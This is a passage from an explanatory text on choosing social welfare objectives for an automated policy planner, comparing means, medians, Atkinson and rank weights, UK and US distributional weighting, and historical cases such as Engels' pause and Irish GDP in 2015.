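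The mean avoids this problem because the average of the changes always equals the change in the average. In the five-household economy, the median change differs from the change in the median under Policies A and B, even though the households stay in the same order. Policy B ranks first on both measures. Compared with doing nothing, the median change is −1 thousand for Policy A, +4 thousand for Policy B and +1 thousand for Policy C, while the median itself changes by −2 thousand, +10 thousand and +1 thousand.

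To tell whether most people gain from a policy, a planner needs the median change in income, which is much harder to find than the mean change. It depends on each person's income both with the policy and without it, and nobody experiences both. Even a perfect experiment shows only the incomes in each group, not which income in one corresponds to which in the other. Suppose three people without the policy have incomes of 10, 20 and 30, and three similar people with it have 19, 21 and 29. The mean effect is +3 either way, but the median change depends on how the incomes match up. If the ranks stay the same, the changes are +9, +1 and −1, and most people gain. If the person on 10 would have had 21 and the person on 20 would have had 19, the changes are +11, −1 and −1, and most people lose.

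### Rules that learn from medians and quantiles

Statisticians have nevertheless developed ways for a computer to learn policies that target medians instead of means. These policies usually assign something, such as a medical treatment or a place on a training course, based on characteristics like age and education.

Liu and Kennedy propose giving the treatment to a group if the group's median outcome is higher with it than without it. They illustrate the rule with a made-up job-training program that makes no difference to people with college degrees. Among people without degrees, the change in income centers on 0 if they don't take the course. If they do, it centers on +22 for 20% of them and on −5 for the other 80%. The mean effect is 0.2 × 22 − 0.8 × 5 = +0.4, so a planner that maximizes the mean trains everyone in this group and leaves most of them worse off. A planner that follows the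 group-median rule doesn't train them.

A planner that maximized the whole population's median would behave more strangely. In the first version of the example, college graduates' incomes improve by about 9 whether or not they take the course. The population's median lies in the gap between the two groups. Training lifts a tenth of the population from below that gap to above it, which raises the overall median, so the planner trains the people without degrees. In the second version, graduates' incomes fall by about 4 with or without the course. Training then lowers the overall median, so the planner cancels the course for people without degrees, even though its effects on them are the same. Liu and Kennedy consider this unfair, and their rule avoids it because it is applied to each group separately.

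On the HIV data, each treatment rule's score was the average of the median CD4 counts in groups of similar patients. The group-median rule scored highest, at about 342. But assigning treatments by group means, or giving everyone the combination, did nearly as well, so the choice between mean and median mattered little in that trial.

This score still takes a mean across groups, so the result depends on how finely the designers divide the population. If each household in the five-household economy is its own group, each group's median is that household's income. The average of the medians is then the ordinary mean, and the planner again chooses Policy A.

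*Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2023) targets the median change instead. Its rule ranks the individual gains within a group from worst to best and treats the group if the gain at a chosen rank, τ, is not negative. With τ at 0.5, this works like a majority vote in which people vote for the treatment if they gain from it. With τ at 0.4, about 60% of the group must gain. Cui and Han call a policymaker who picks a low τ "prudent", since a low τ means a treatment is approved only if most people benefit, and one who picks a high τ "negligent".

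Because experiments don't reveal individual gains, the method compares the worst case of each choice. In the experiment with three people in each group, the incomes can be matched one to one in six ways, which give a median change of −1, +1 or +9. Adopting the policy risks a median change of −1, while rejecting it risks missing a change of +9, so the planner has less to regret if it adopts. Cui and Han apply this reasoning to every distribution of gains that fits the data and show how extra assumptions can narrow the range.

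Cui and Han tried their method on data from a large US job-training experiment and from a study of critically ill patients, where the decision was whether to perform a diagnostic procedure. In both, the effects varied widely between people, and the rule assigned treatment to more groups as τ rose. Rules that compared quantiles of the outcomes, as the change in the median does, showed no such pattern, so a policymaker couldn't use them to set a level of caution. They suggest using their rule to check decisions that rest on averages. If a policy has a positive mean effect but fails the majority vote, a few large gains may account for the positive mean.

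That would be a useful check on Policy A, which two households would support and three would oppose. But this kind of prudence doesn't specifically protect the poor. With τ at 0.2, a planner compares the worst change under each policy, which is −2 thousand for Policies A and B and −7 thousand for Policy C. All three are negative, so it does nothing. It ranks Policy C lowest because the richest household's income would fall from 100 to 93 thousand.

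## Measures that give extra weight to the worse-off

Policy C raises the poorest household's income from 10 to 18 thousand, yet neither the mean nor the median ranks it first. A planner will choose Policy C if an extra thousand counts for more when it goes to a poorer household, but the designers have to decide how much more.

### The Atkinson family

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of social welfare functions in which one number, the inequality aversion ε, settles this. A person with income y has the welfare weight

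weight = 1 / y^ε

If ε is 0, everyone has the same weight. If ε is 1, a person's weight halves each time their income doubles, and if ε is 2, it falls to a quarter.

Each weight is the value of one more unit of income, so integrating the weights over income gives the value of a person's whole income. That value is y^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or log y if ε is 1, plus a constant that doesn't affect any ranking. Social welfare is the average of these values across the population.

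That average is hard to interpret, so Atkinson converted it back into money. The equally distributed equivalent is the income which, if everyone had it, would give the same average as the actual distribution:

equally distributed equivalent = (average of y^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

When ε is 1, this becomes the geometric mean, which for five households is the fifth root of their incomes multiplied together.

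With ε at 2, the do-nothing incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand score the same as five incomes of 22.9 thousand each. That figure is 1 divided by 0.0437, the average of 1/10, 1/20, 1/30, 1/40 and 1/100. Since the actual mean income is 40 thousand, anyone who accepts an ε of 2 should be willing to give up 43% of the economy's income in exchange for complete equality.

| Equally distributed equivalent (thousands) | ε = 0 (mean) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
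|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 34.7 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Policy A | 50 | 39.4 | 31.1 | 21.5 |
| Policy B | 43 | 36.7 | 30.6 | 21.0 |
| Policy C | 41 | 37.5 | 34.6 | 30.3 |

The planner picks Policy A if ε is below about 0.66 and Policy C if it is higher. Policy C also beats doing nothing at every value of ε.

Policy A ranks above doing nothing when ε is 1 but below it when ε is 2. When ε is 1, a given percentage change in income counts the same for every household, so gains of 53% for household 5 and 5% for household 4 outweigh losses of 10%, 10% and 7% for the other three. When ε is 2, a 10% loss for household 1 counts ten times as much as a 10% loss for household 5, and the losses outweigh the gains. The ranking reverses at an ε of about 1.27.

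### What ε means in a transfer

Few people have an opinion about whether ε should be 1 or 2. The economist Arthur Okun made the choice more concrete by comparing redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. Some of the money that a government takes from a richer person never reaches the poorer one, because of administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. People can choose ε by deciding how much of the money could be lost before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.

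With Atkinson's weights, a small transfer raises social welfare if the share that arrives is larger than

(poorer person's income / richer person's income)^ε

| ε | Largest acceptable loss if the richer person has twice the income | If the richer person has ten times the income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.25 | 58% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the UK Treasury, recommends checking any proposed value of ε against such losses. High values can justify surprisingly large ones. With ε at 2, a planner would take 50 thousand from household 5 to give household 1 an extra 1.2 thousand, even if the other 48.8 thousand were lost. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to choose a lower ε.

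High values of ε also make the score very sensitive to a single low recorded income. If a clerk types household 1's income as 0.1 thousand instead of 10 thousand, the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 2 falls from 22.9 to 0.5 thousand. At any ε of 1 or more, a single household with a recorded income of zero makes the score zero. Real surveys contain such households, including business owners who had a bad year and people who didn't answer properly, so designers have to decide how to treat them before a planner starts maximizing.

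### Maximin, the Nash product and rank weights

As ε rises without limit, the equally distributed equivalent approaches the lowest income, so the Atkinson family runs from the mean to maximin. Under maximin, doing nothing scores 10, Policy A scores 9, Policy B scores 8 and Policy C scores 18.

Under maximin, a policy that gave household 1 an income of 10.1 thousand and everyone else 11 thousand would rank above doing nothing, although mean income would fall from 40 thousand to 10.8 thousand. Rawls applied a similar principle to the basic institutions of a society, and gave basic liberties priority over it. He didn't propose maximin as a formula for scoring every policy.

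The Nash product multiplies everyone's incomes together. It ranks policies the same way as the Atkinson formula at ε = 1, because the formula then gives the geometric mean, which is a root of that product. The name comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the parties maximize the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. A planner who multiplies these gains instead of incomes may rank policies differently.

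AI researchers have used this range of functions outside economic policy. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a language model that drafts statements for a group of people who disagree. A second model predicts how much each person would endorse each draft, and a social welfare function combines the predictions to select one. A single parameter moves the function from the mean through the Nash product to the minimum. Even selecting by the mean significantly raised the lowest level of agreement in the group. The choice of function may therefore matter less when the options that please most people also please the least satisfied person, which isn't the case with Policies A and C.

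In 1976 Sen proposed instead that a person's weight depend on their income rank. With five households, the weights from poorest to richest are in the proportions 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Averaging incomes with these weights gives the same score as multiplying the mean by (1 − Gini). This score ranks Policy C first. Some AI planners maximize a closely related measure, the product of equality and productivity.

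The next table compares the weights at the do-nothing incomes. Except under maximin, household 3's weight is 1.

| | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 | Household 4 | Household 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ε = 1, Nash product | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| ε = 2 | 9 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Rank weights | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
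| Maximin | all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rank weights don't depend on how far apart incomes are. Household 5 has a weight of 0.2 whether its income is 41 thousand or 41 million, and household 1's weight doesn't rise if that household falls further into poverty. The advantage is that a mistyped income can't make any weight extremely large, and a household with no income doesn't reduce the score to zero.

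Designers can make rank weights steeper. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, set out a standard family in which a person at rank t, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, has the weight

weight = (k − 1) × (1 − t)^(k−2)

With k = 2 this is the plain mean, with k = 3 it gives Sen's weights, and higher values shift weight toward the bottom. Their own proposal is to average the incomes of the poorest fraction α of the population. With α at 40%, this covers the two poorest households, whose incomes average 15 thousand if the planner does nothing and 21.5 thousand under Policy C. This measure is easy to explain, but it does not change when income is transferred from household 2 to household 1. It therefore fails the stricter version of the Pigou–Dalton principle, which requires such a transfer to raise social welfare.

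All these formulas fix the degree of inequality aversion in advance. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) instead builds social welfare functions from axioms under which inequality aversion increases or decreases, and applies them to medical triage, among other things. Someone might accept large losses to lift people out of hunger but not to narrow a gap between the comfortable and the rich. A constant ε can't represent that view, because it makes the relative weight given to two people depend only on the ratio of their incomes.

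### Utilitarians and prioritarians

People can support the same ε for different reasons. Utilitarians, who weight everyone's well-being equally, can favor giving money to the poor because the same amount adds more to the well-being of someone who has little. Prioritarians accept this reason, but also think an equal gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. If u(y) is the well-being a person gets from income y, utilitarians add up u(y) across people, while prioritarians add up g(u(y)), where g rises more and more slowly as well-being increases.

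The best-known argument for the utilitarian side is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person and society as a whole rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are equal if society also treats everyone alike.

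Prioritarians have to give up the principle that a planner should accept any gamble that everyone affected prefers. For example, two people can either each have a well-being of 4 for certain or toss a coin that gives the winner 9 and the loser 0. Each expects 4.5 from the toss, so both prefer it if they care only about their expected well-being. A planner that adds up the square roots of well-being rejects the toss, because it scores the safe option at 2 + 2 = 4 and the toss at 3 + 0 = 3, whoever wins.

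The legal scholar Matthew Adler, a leading defender of prioritarianism, accepts this kind of result. He thinks the planner should look at how people's lives will actually go, and one of the two is certain to end up with nothing. Sen gave another reply, which concerns the meaning of "utility" in the theorem. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between risks. Without a further argument that they also measure how well off people are, the theorem doesn't show that society should add up well-being.

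A strong example for prioritarians involves two people with the same income, one of whom has a well-being of 1 because of a chronic illness while the other has 7. A grant would raise the ill person to 2 or the healthy person to 9. A utilitarian planner gives it to the healthy person, who gains more. The planner that adds up square roots gives it to the ill person, since √2 − √1 is 0.41 and √9 − √7 is 0.35. A planner that applies ε to income treats the two people the same because their incomes are equal.

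The theorem creates a problem for anyone who wants a planner to respect what people would choose for themselves under risk. But it gives designers no reason to use mean income, which neither side supports unless an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good.

### The two things inside ε

When ε is applied to income, it reflects both the diminishing benefit of money and any priority given to the badly off. Suppose that well-being is the square root of income and that a prioritarian planner adds up the square roots of well-being. The planner is then adding up fourth roots of income, which is the Atkinson formula with ε = 0.75. A utilitarian who thinks that money loses its value somewhat faster could also arrive at 0.75, and would choose the same policies without giving the badly off any priority.

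The utilitarian and the prioritarian would disagree about ε if the designers replaced income with life satisfaction as the per-person index. Satisfaction already reflects the diminishing benefit of money, so the utilitarian would want an ε of 0 and the prioritarian an ε of 0.5. A planner that kept 0.75 would adjust for the diminishing benefit twice. Freeman and Groom make a similar distinction in their analysis of how much future consumption should count. They trace falling weights to two curves, one that converts consumption into utility and another, applied to utility itself, that they identify with Adler's prioritarianism. The standard discounting formula leaves out the second curve.

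The score in the LLM Economist favors people with lower incomes in two ways. It uses a utility that rises more slowly as income grows, and it divides that utility by income before tax. The designers could defend each step, but together the steps favor lower incomes more strongly than either would alone.

A utilitarian can also value equality because the public does. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) includes people's preferences about the distribution in their utilities, then sums those utilities. It distinguishes several things people might want to equalize, such as the choices open to them, what they choose, or how well off they end up. These preferences would be hard for an AI system to learn from behavior. In a large population, no single person's choices affect the overall distribution, so under conditions that the paper specifies, someone who cares deeply about equality will shop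 and work just like someone who doesn't care about it. A system trained on purchases and working hours would miss the preference, and researchers would have to ask people about it.

Choosing ε doesn't settle how a planner should handle uncertainty. Suppose ε is 1, and one policy has equal chances of producing an equally distributed equivalent of 10 or 40 thousand, while another produces 22 thousand for certain. A planner that averages the equivalents scores the risky policy at 25 thousand and chooses it, while one that averages their logarithms scores it at the equivalent of 20 thousand and chooses the safe policy. Both planners would rank the policies the same way if the distribution each would produce were known. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024), which applies Atkinson's approach to choosing treatments, warns that the choice between such scores can matter in practice.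 It matters for any planner that averages its score over many simulated futures.

### Weights for desert and fairness

So far, a household's weight has depended only on how much it has or where it ranks. Many people also care why a household is rich or poor. One household may have an income of 20 thousand because a factory closed, and another because its members prefer short hours. Atkinson's formula gives both the same weight.

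In 2016 Saez and the economist Stefanie Stantcheva proposed letting designers choose the weights directly. Their generalized welfare weights can depend on effort, luck, taxes already paid, or whether someone would work if benefits didn't exist. To evaluate a small tax reform, the planner multiplies each person's gain or loss by that person's weight and adds up the results. The planner keeps making small reforms until no revenue-neutral reform has a positive total.

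This fits easily into existing tax theory because it changes only G, the average weight on people above a given income, in Saez's formula for the best tax rate. If the designers raise G from 0 to 0.5 because they think top earners deserve to keep more of their income, the best top rate in the earlier example drops from 73% to 57%. Saez and Stantcheva argue that such weights can explain features of real tax systems that standard formulas don't explain well, such as the reluctance to support people who could work but don't.

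One practical objection is that a tax authority can see income but usually can't see effort, so a planner would need a proxy for effort. Using hours worked would penalize people who care for a relative, and using past earnings would penalize people who were ill.

The economist Itai Sher showed in 2024 that the weights lead to inconsistent comparisons between tax policies whenever they don't have a utilitarian structure. Each small reform may look like an improvement by the weights in force at the time. But a chain of such judgments also implies a ranking of the first policy against the last, and different chains can imply opposite rankings. The final recommendation of a planner that searches in small steps could therefore depend on where it started and which path it took. Designers who care about desert would do better to build it into what they count for each person, or to rule out certain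 policies from the start, than to rely on adjustable weights alone.

A milder form of the problem can arise in ordinary government practice. Freeman and Groom point out that if officials use one value of ε to compare people and another to compare years, and measure both against an average that the policy itself changes, the results may not be consistent with any single social welfare function.

### The UK value

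The UK government publishes an ε for anyone to use. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to assessing spending proposals, gives this welfare weight for a group:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size. A pound then counts about 2.5 times as much for a group with half the median income as for one at the median. Analysts don't have to use these weights for every proposal, but when they do, they must also show the unweighted results.

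The table applies the formula to the five-household economy, treating each household as its own group.

| Compared with doing nothing (thousands) | Total gain, unweighted | Total gain, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +50 | +2.9 |
| Policy B | +15 | +2.1 |
| Policy C | +5 | +40.0 |

An official who saw both columns would know that the case for Policy A depends on counting every pound equally. But the formula with fixed weights is accurate only for small changes. It applies a weight of 0.21 to household 5's entire gain of 53 thousand, although the weight should fall to 0.12 as the household gains. The full Atkinson formula with ε = 1.3 puts Policy A slightly below doing nothing, at 27.4 against 27.5. A planner that considers large reforms should therefore use the full formula instead of a fixed table of weights.

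HM Treasury describes 1.3 as an estimate of how fast the benefit of money diminishes, from a review of international evidence. On that reading it includes no extra priority for the badly off, and a prioritarian would want a higher number. Freeman and Groom assembled the main UK evidence:

| Source of the estimate | ε |
|---|---|
| How reported well-being varies with income | 1.32 |
| Current income tax rates | 1.52 |
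| Income tax rates, 1949–2010 | about 1.57 |
| How consumption responds to interest rates | 1.58 |
| How much insurance people buy | 2.19 |
| Pooled estimate | 1.53 |

The estimates from taxes assume that the tax system imposes the same loss of utility on everyone, and use actual tax rates to work out the ε that this implies. For a taxpayer with an average rate of 20% and a marginal rate of 30%, ε is 1.6. Real tax rates also reflect revenue needs, work incentives and political bargaining, so these estimates are weak evidence of what the public thinks is fair. The insurance figure measures how much people dislike risk to themselves, which isn't the same as disliking inequality between other people. The estimates also depend on context, and those from foreign aid can be below 1, perhaps because governments care less about poverty abroad.

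Opinions vary just as widely. In the reviewers' survey the median answer was 1, though the expert subgroup's median was 1.4, and a separate survey of philosophers pointed to 1.25. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, both for welfare weights and for discounting, where the Treasury had been using 1. They describe this as a deliberate choice informed by several kinds of evidence, and the use of a single value as a simplifying convention. In the five-household economy, raising the value from 1.25 to 1.3 is enough to move Policy A from slightly better than doing nothing to slightly worse.

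They also want weighted results to become standard whenever a proposal affects rich and poor differently, and they found problems with the current weights. One is that a group's median income doesn't show how poor its poorest members are. In a simulation of UK incomes, people in the poorest fifth had an average weight of 4.08 relative to mean income, but using that fifth's median income gave a weight of only 3.44.

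The Treasury published its response to the Green Book discount rate review on October 28, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The University of York (2026) announced that the government had lowered its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. This change doesn't by itself alter the 1.3 in the formula for welfare weights.

Finding out who benefits can be harder than choosing the exponent. A study in the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market to another. If a new bus route raises rents in a poor district, part of the gain goes to landlords. A planner that weighted the gain as if it all went to poor tenants would overstate the route's value.

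### The US value and its withdrawal

The United States adopted similar weights and dropped them within about fifteen months. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guide to analyzing the costs and benefits of new rules. The revision allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with an ε of 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it first applied to proposed rules, starting on March 1, 2024. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, appeared that year. An economist who worked on the analysis at the Food and Drug Administration describes it in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).

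In January 2025 the new Trump administration issued an executive order against the revision. OMB withdrew the revision in February and reinstated the 2003 version. Vought (2025) then withdrew the revision of a companion guide for federal programs and restored the 1992 edition in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the draft, still supported updating the 2003 guidance, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

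Supporters believe the weights correct a measurement error. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, argues that unweighted analysis leaves out the fact that extra income benefits people less the more they already have.

Critics reply that the weights change the purpose of policy analysis. Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects that the revision moved the analysis from efficiency toward redistribution. The economist Donald Kenkel argued that the draft no longer described the method that most practitioners accept. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, would keep market values for the main estimate and report net benefits for each group separately, so that officials could do the weighing themselves. *Improving Distributional Analysis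 in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) adds that agencies face problems with models and data when working out who gains and who pays.

Blomquist's suggestion works for officials but not for a planner, which needs the weights before it can rank anything.

The critics have a stronger case when there is a cheaper way to redistribute. With ε at 1.4, a dollar for household 1 counts for 25 times as much as a dollar for household 5, so a planner would approve a regulation that cost household 5 $20 for every dollar that reached household 1. If the tax system can deliver the same dollar at a cost of $2, both households could do better with a tax transfer than with the regulation. The planner will compare the two only if it can also change taxes. If it controls only regulations, its designers could cap the ratio of the weights at the cost of transferring a dollar through the tax system, provided they expect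 the government to make that transfer.

### Learning policies from data

Everything so far assumes that the planner knows how each policy affects each household, but in practice it has to estimate these effects, often from an experiment. *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov, 2021) shows how to do this with rank weights.

Suppose an experiment offered job training to some people at random and recorded everyone's later earnings. The designers specify which rules for assigning training they would allow, such as "train everyone below a certain age whose past income was below a certain level". For each rule, a computer estimates the distribution of earnings that would result, using the people whose treatment matched the rule. It then calculates each distribution's rank-weighted score and selects the rule with the highest score.

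The plain mean lets the planner decide about each group separately, by checking whether training raises the group's average earnings. With rank weights it has to consider all groups together, because training one group changes where everyone else ranks. One might expect this to require much more data. But *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports that the worst-case shortfall from the best allowed rule shrinks at the same rate as for the mean, in proportion to

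√(v / n)

where n is the number of people in the data and v measures how complicated the allowed rules are. Four times as many people cut this bound in half, and no method can achieve a faster rate in every case. A shortage of data is therefore a poor general excuse for giving a planner the mean.

Later work covers more measures. Fan and colleagues provide a method for the average income of the poorest fraction. *Producing Policy Recommendations* also describes a framework by Terschuur (2025) that can target inequality of opportunity or mobility between generations.

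Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, distinguish measures that average some function of income, such as the Atkinson family, from measures that don't. With the first kind, the planner can replace each person's income with the function's value and then use any method designed for the mean. For the Atkinson measure at ε = 1, that function is the logarithm. This doesn't work for measures such as the Gini coefficient, or the ratio of the poorer half's mean income to the overall mean, because each person's contribution depends on quantities like the median, which change with the policy.

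Their method handles this second kind without an experiment. It uses machine learning to estimate how likely each person was to receive the treatment, given their characteristics, and reweights the data to correct for errors in those estimates. The designers don't have to choose the rule's complexity in advance, because the method learns the best rule at each level of complexity from one part of the data, tests it on another part, and subtracts a small penalty for complexity. With enough data, and under the paper's assumptions, the expected shortfall is close to that of the best compromise between rules too simple to fit the population and rules too complicated to learn.

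The guarantee applies to whatever measure the designers supply. Several of the paper's example measures reward only equality, such as a low Gini coefficient. In the five-household economy, destroying 60 thousand of household 5's income would lower the Gini from 0.40 to 0.23 without raising anyone else's income. A planner whose objective was a low Gini would count this as a large improvement.

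## Cases where averages rose while typical welfare fell

Policy A in the five-household economy raises mean income by a quarter while three of the five households lose. Few real cases are so stark, but averages and typical welfare have often diverged. Sometimes ordinary people became worse off, but more often their situation barely changed or improved more slowly than the average. A planner that maximizes the median would reject growth that lowers typical incomes but accept growth that raises them even a little.

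These cases compare different years rather than the policies a planner would choose between, so they can show that a measure missed something but not that a different policy would have done better.

### Output and wages in industrial Britain

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described the misery of workers in Manchester and other English towns, when British industry was producing more than ever. In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen called the period "Engels' pause". By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (the wage adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

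Allen's explanation is that the new machines made capital more profitable. The profit rate doubled, and profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. Capitalists reinvested much of the money, and wages rose quickly once enough capital had built up. A planner with a long horizon and a low discount rate might accept that tradeoff. But someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would have been 65 by 1840, if still alive, and most of the gains went to their grandchildren.

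Historians disagree about how long the pause was. Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. Gregory Clark's 2005 series for building workers shows larger and earlier gains, largely because he uses a different price index. Allen compared the two indexes part by part and built a new one from the components that looked most reliable, and the result was closer to Feinstein's. Ordinary wages nearly stagnated for two generations in Feinstein's series and lagged in Clark's, but the typical wage was not lower in 1840 than in 1780 in either series.

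Wages don't account for lost leisure. Hans-Joachim Voth used witness statements from court cases to reconstruct how people spent their days, and found that the working year had become much longer by the early 19th century. An index that counted leisure would therefore look worse than one that counted only annual earnings. Some workers also did far worse than the average. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers at the peak, and their earnings collapsed as power looms spread. Because they were a small minority of workers, a median wage would not have shown their losses either.

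England's population also roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and Britain was at war with France for much of that time. In earlier centuries, population growth had tended to push wages down. Without industrialization, wages might have fallen instead of stagnating. A planner that maximized typical wages might therefore still have built the factories, but it would have learned little about those wages from output.

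### Richer but shorter

Income per head in the United States grew by roughly half between 1830 and 1860, while Americans became shorter. Native-born white men averaged 173.5 cm if born in 1830, 170.6 cm if born in 1860, and 169.1 cm if born in 1890. Dora Costa and Richard Steckel published these figures in 1997, drawing largely on military records. Average height didn't return to its 1830 level until the generation born around the 1920s.

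Genes explain much of the difference in height between two people, but a population's genes hardly change in 30 years, so a fall in average height over that period suggests that children were eating worse or falling ill more often. Towns were growing, canals and railroads carried infections along with freight, and families who left farming had to buy their meat and milk.

Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz argued in 2017 that the decline in height might be an illusion because many of the soldiers were volunteers. When the economy is doing well, tall and healthy men may find better jobs elsewhere, so the army recruits shorter men even if the population is not getting shorter. Ariell Zimran tested this by linking soldiers to census records and correcting for who was likely to enlist. The correction changed the shape of the trend, but average height still fell by 0.64 inches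 (1.6 cm) between men born in 1832 and men born in 1860.

So the typical health of these men probably got worse while average income rose. Switching from mean to median income wouldn't have revealed this, because Robert Margo's wage series show that ordinary workers' real wages were also rising over the period as a whole. A planner would have needed a per-person index that included health. The index would also have needed broader data than the height series, which covers only white men in a country where about one person in eight was enslaved in 1860.

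### Richer but less satisfied

Consumption per head in China roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010. In a 2012 paper, the economist Richard Easterlin and three colleagues looked for a matching rise in life satisfaction and didn't find one. The World Values Survey, which asks people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10, gave these averages:

| Year | Average life satisfaction in China |
|---|---|
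| 1990 | 7.3 |
| 1995 | 6.8 |
| 2001 | 6.5 |
| 2007 | 6.8 |

Easterlin and colleagues linked the fall to unemployment and the loss of the social safety net. State-owned firms laid off tens of millions of workers, many of whom had relied on their employers for housing, health care and pensions. Satisfaction fell among the poorest third and rose among the richest third, so the average understates the fall among the poorest.

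The 1990 baseline is doubtful because the survey included too many educated city dwellers, who had secure jobs at the time. People may also have raised their standards as they watched others get rich. Sen objected to satisfaction measures because people can get used to hardship, but they can get used to prosperity too. Over the same 20 years, life expectancy rose by more than five years and hundreds of millions of people left extreme poverty.

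Neither consumption nor life satisfaction seems to be an adequate measure of how welfare changed in China in the 1990s. A planner that maximized consumption would count the decade as a great success, while one that maximized life satisfaction would count it as a failure. A laid-off steelworker's welfare probably did fall, and an index of job security and access to health care would have detected the decline without relying on reported satisfaction. But if a farmer's daughter who found factory work in the city reported lower life satisfaction than her parents did in 1990, that would be weak evidence that her life was worse than theirs.

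Egypt's real GDP per head grew by about a fifth between 2005 and 2010, while the share of Egyptians whom the polling company Gallup classed as "thriving" fell from 29% to 11%. Gallup counts people as thriving if they rate their present life at 7 or more out of 10 and expect to rate it at 8 or more in five years. Mass protests began in January 2011 and soon brought down the government.

Measures of income inequality wouldn't have warned a planner. Household surveys put Egypt's Gini only a little above 0.3, and it had been drifting down. World Bank researchers later estimated from house prices that the surveys missed much of the income at the top, so inequality was probably higher than it looked. But the researchers who have studied the fall in satisfaction mostly point to a shortage of good jobs, poor public services and corruption, most of which household income wouldn't reflect. Of the measures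 in this case, only the satisfaction question showed that something had gone badly wrong, and a planner couldn't have used it to work out what to fix.

### Irish GDP in 2015

In July 2016 Ireland's statistical office announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. The economist Paul Krugman called the figure "leprechaun economics". Consumer spending had grown by about 4.5% and employment by less than 3%.

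Most of the jump came from a few multinational companies that moved assets, especially patents and other intellectual property, onto the books of their Irish subsidiaries. Once an Irish subsidiary owns a patent, Irish output can include the profit on goods that a contractor makes in Asia and sells in Germany. The statisticians were following international rules, and the companies were seeking lower taxes, so nobody set out to inflate the growth rate.

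The same thing could happen in the five-household economy. Suppose its GDP equals the households' combined income of 200 thousand, and a foreign company then registers a patent there that earns 100 thousand a year for shareholders abroad. GDP rises by 50%, but every household's income stays the same.

Gross national income, which subtracts profits that go to foreign owners, would correct this simple example, but it only partly corrected Ireland's figures because it still included the part of the new output that covered depreciation of the patents. In 2017 the statistical office introduced a modified version that also removes depreciation on foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft, as well as the retained profits of companies that had moved only their headquarters to Ireland. Modified gross national income for 2015 is about two thirds of GDP.

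Typical welfare in Ireland rose in 2015, but by much less than the quarter by which GDP grew. Residents benefited somewhat from the relocations, since corporation tax receipts rose by around half. But a planner that maximized Irish GDP would have wrongly concluded from that year that attracting a few patents does more good than years of work on housing or schools. Any one of median income, household consumption or employment would have corrected this mistake.

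### American incomes since 1980

The gap between mean and median is easiest to follow in the United States, where the data are good and economists have debated them for years. *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) shows the Census Bureau's series for real median household income rising 56%, from $56,230 in 1967, when the series begins, to $87,460 in 2025. GDP per head more than doubled over the same period.

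Part of that gap arises because income is measured per household, and the average household has shrunk from about 3.3 members in 1967 to about 2.5 now, so the same income goes further. Dividing income by the square root of household size, as in the earlier example, turns the 56% rise into roughly 78%. Typical income still grew much less than output, but the gap is smaller than in the unadjusted figures.

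The years after 1999 look worse. The Census Bureau's median household income was about 7% lower in 2014 than in 1999, although GDP per head had grown by more than a tenth. The decline began before the financial crisis of 2008. But this series counts only cash income before tax, so it leaves out employers' health insurance contributions, food assistance and Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), all of which were growing. The Congressional Budget Office includes most of these, subtracts federal taxes and adjusts for household size. Its figures show modest growth in the middle of the distribution, which lagged growth in GDP per head.

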